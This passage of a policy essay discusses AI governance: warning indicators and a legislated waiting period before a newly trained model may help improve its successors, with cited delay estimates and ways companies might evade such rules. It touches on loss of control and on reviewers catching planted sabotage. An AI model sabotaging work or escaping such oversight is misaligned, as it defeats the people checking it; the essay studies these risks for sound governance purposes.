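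Having more indicators also means more false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, a government with 14 independent indicators has a 77% chance of at least one that year, and a government with four has a 34% chance. Ministers who write such letters every year will soon start using standard wording. A short list would keep the letters rare enough to make news.

An independent testing body would have to make the declaration, and the minister would have to answer. A company could still delay the figures or remove them from published reports, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. So the law should treat a missing figure as if it had passed its threshold. A minister who had to explain to the legislature why a company's data hadn't arrived would have a personal reason to ask for it.

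### A speed limit for AI research

All of these designs require someone to decide that things have become worse. Dario Amodei's proposal mostly avoids this. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing AI development in general. The speed limit is a waiting period. After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it may not use that model to improve later ones until the period ends.

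Amodei's reason is that recursive self-improvement is a spectrum. Companies have long used AI for small jobs such as filtering data, and at the far end an AI system would build its successor without human help or understanding. People who want to ban the far end have to say where it starts, which is the difficulty with several bills before Congress. A waiting period avoids this problem because it begins on the day a model finishes training, whether or not anyone thinks the model is dangerous, and ends on a date everybody can work out.

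This makes clear which action would break the rule. To check whether a company had broken it, a journalist would need to know when training ended and when the model started work on its successors. Officials wouldn't have to announce an emergency and risk being blamed for a false alarm. The company would have to answer for a violation, and it couldn't reply that some other government or company should act first.

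Because the wait is a fixed number of days, it would also restrict a company more as its research speeds up, which is the situation people fear. No one would have to detect the acceleration. If a company produces a new model every six months, a 60-day wait keeps the newest one out of its research for a third of that time. If it produces one every month, the wait keeps its research always at least two models behind.

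Amodei proposes that the law start with a period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic describes its own steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that the new model can still do safety and security work during the 14 days.

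The AI Futures Project has estimated what the waits would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, likes the idea but wants a longer period. His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
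| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A two-month delay is short compared with the two years or more that Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices need. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

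The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from losing control, so six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. He considers this generous because it assumes that research stops during each wait. In reality, Anthropic continues its research with older models, which is why Lifland's numbers are so much smaller. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

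Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next models from November to January. In Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Six weeks may matter a good deal to Anthropic's position among its rivals and still barely change when AI becomes dangerous, because the rest of its research continues.

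A wait also gives outsiders time to examine a model before it influences the next one. METR's official review of Anthropic's February risk report took 63 days, and its later assessment of the company's acceleration took 78. Each would have fitted into a 90-day wait, but neither would have fitted into one of 60 or 14 days.

The rule still requires someone to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait and what counts as research aimed at improving later models. Under Anthropic's experiment, the company decides both. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned this sort of arrangement after Amodei's first essay in September, asking whether the AI industry should police itself. A company that wanted to avoid the wait could release many small improvements, none of them significant by itself. It could also have the new model write training data and call that product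 work, or call the research safety work, which is exempt. Lifland and colleagues point out that auditors would have to be able to recognize when AI is doing AI research. A company could also do the forbidden work on computers that no auditor watches, which is why Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even rules about delay depend on checking how companies use their computing power.

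A cap on the computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable would slow them down immediately. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate such a cap as about as good as delaying deployment, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a delay has more effect in the long run. They also describe a "freeze", under which no model above a chosen level of capability may do AI research. A freeze is a bright line, and enforcing it would require measuring capability.

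The speed limit alone is a poor warning because the wait is the same in a quiet year as in an alarming one, so voters can't tell from it whether the danger is growing. They could if the agency used the indicators to decide when to extend the wait. Suppose the law set 90 days, and lengthened the period to 180 whenever a company's progress had sped up by half or its reviewers had missed more planted sabotage than the year before. The headline would be "The government has doubled the waiting period," and the indicators would be the reason. The agency would have to justify any return to 90 days in public, and a company that withheld its results would stay at 180. Companies that wanted the shorter wait would have a commercial reason to show that people can still check the work.
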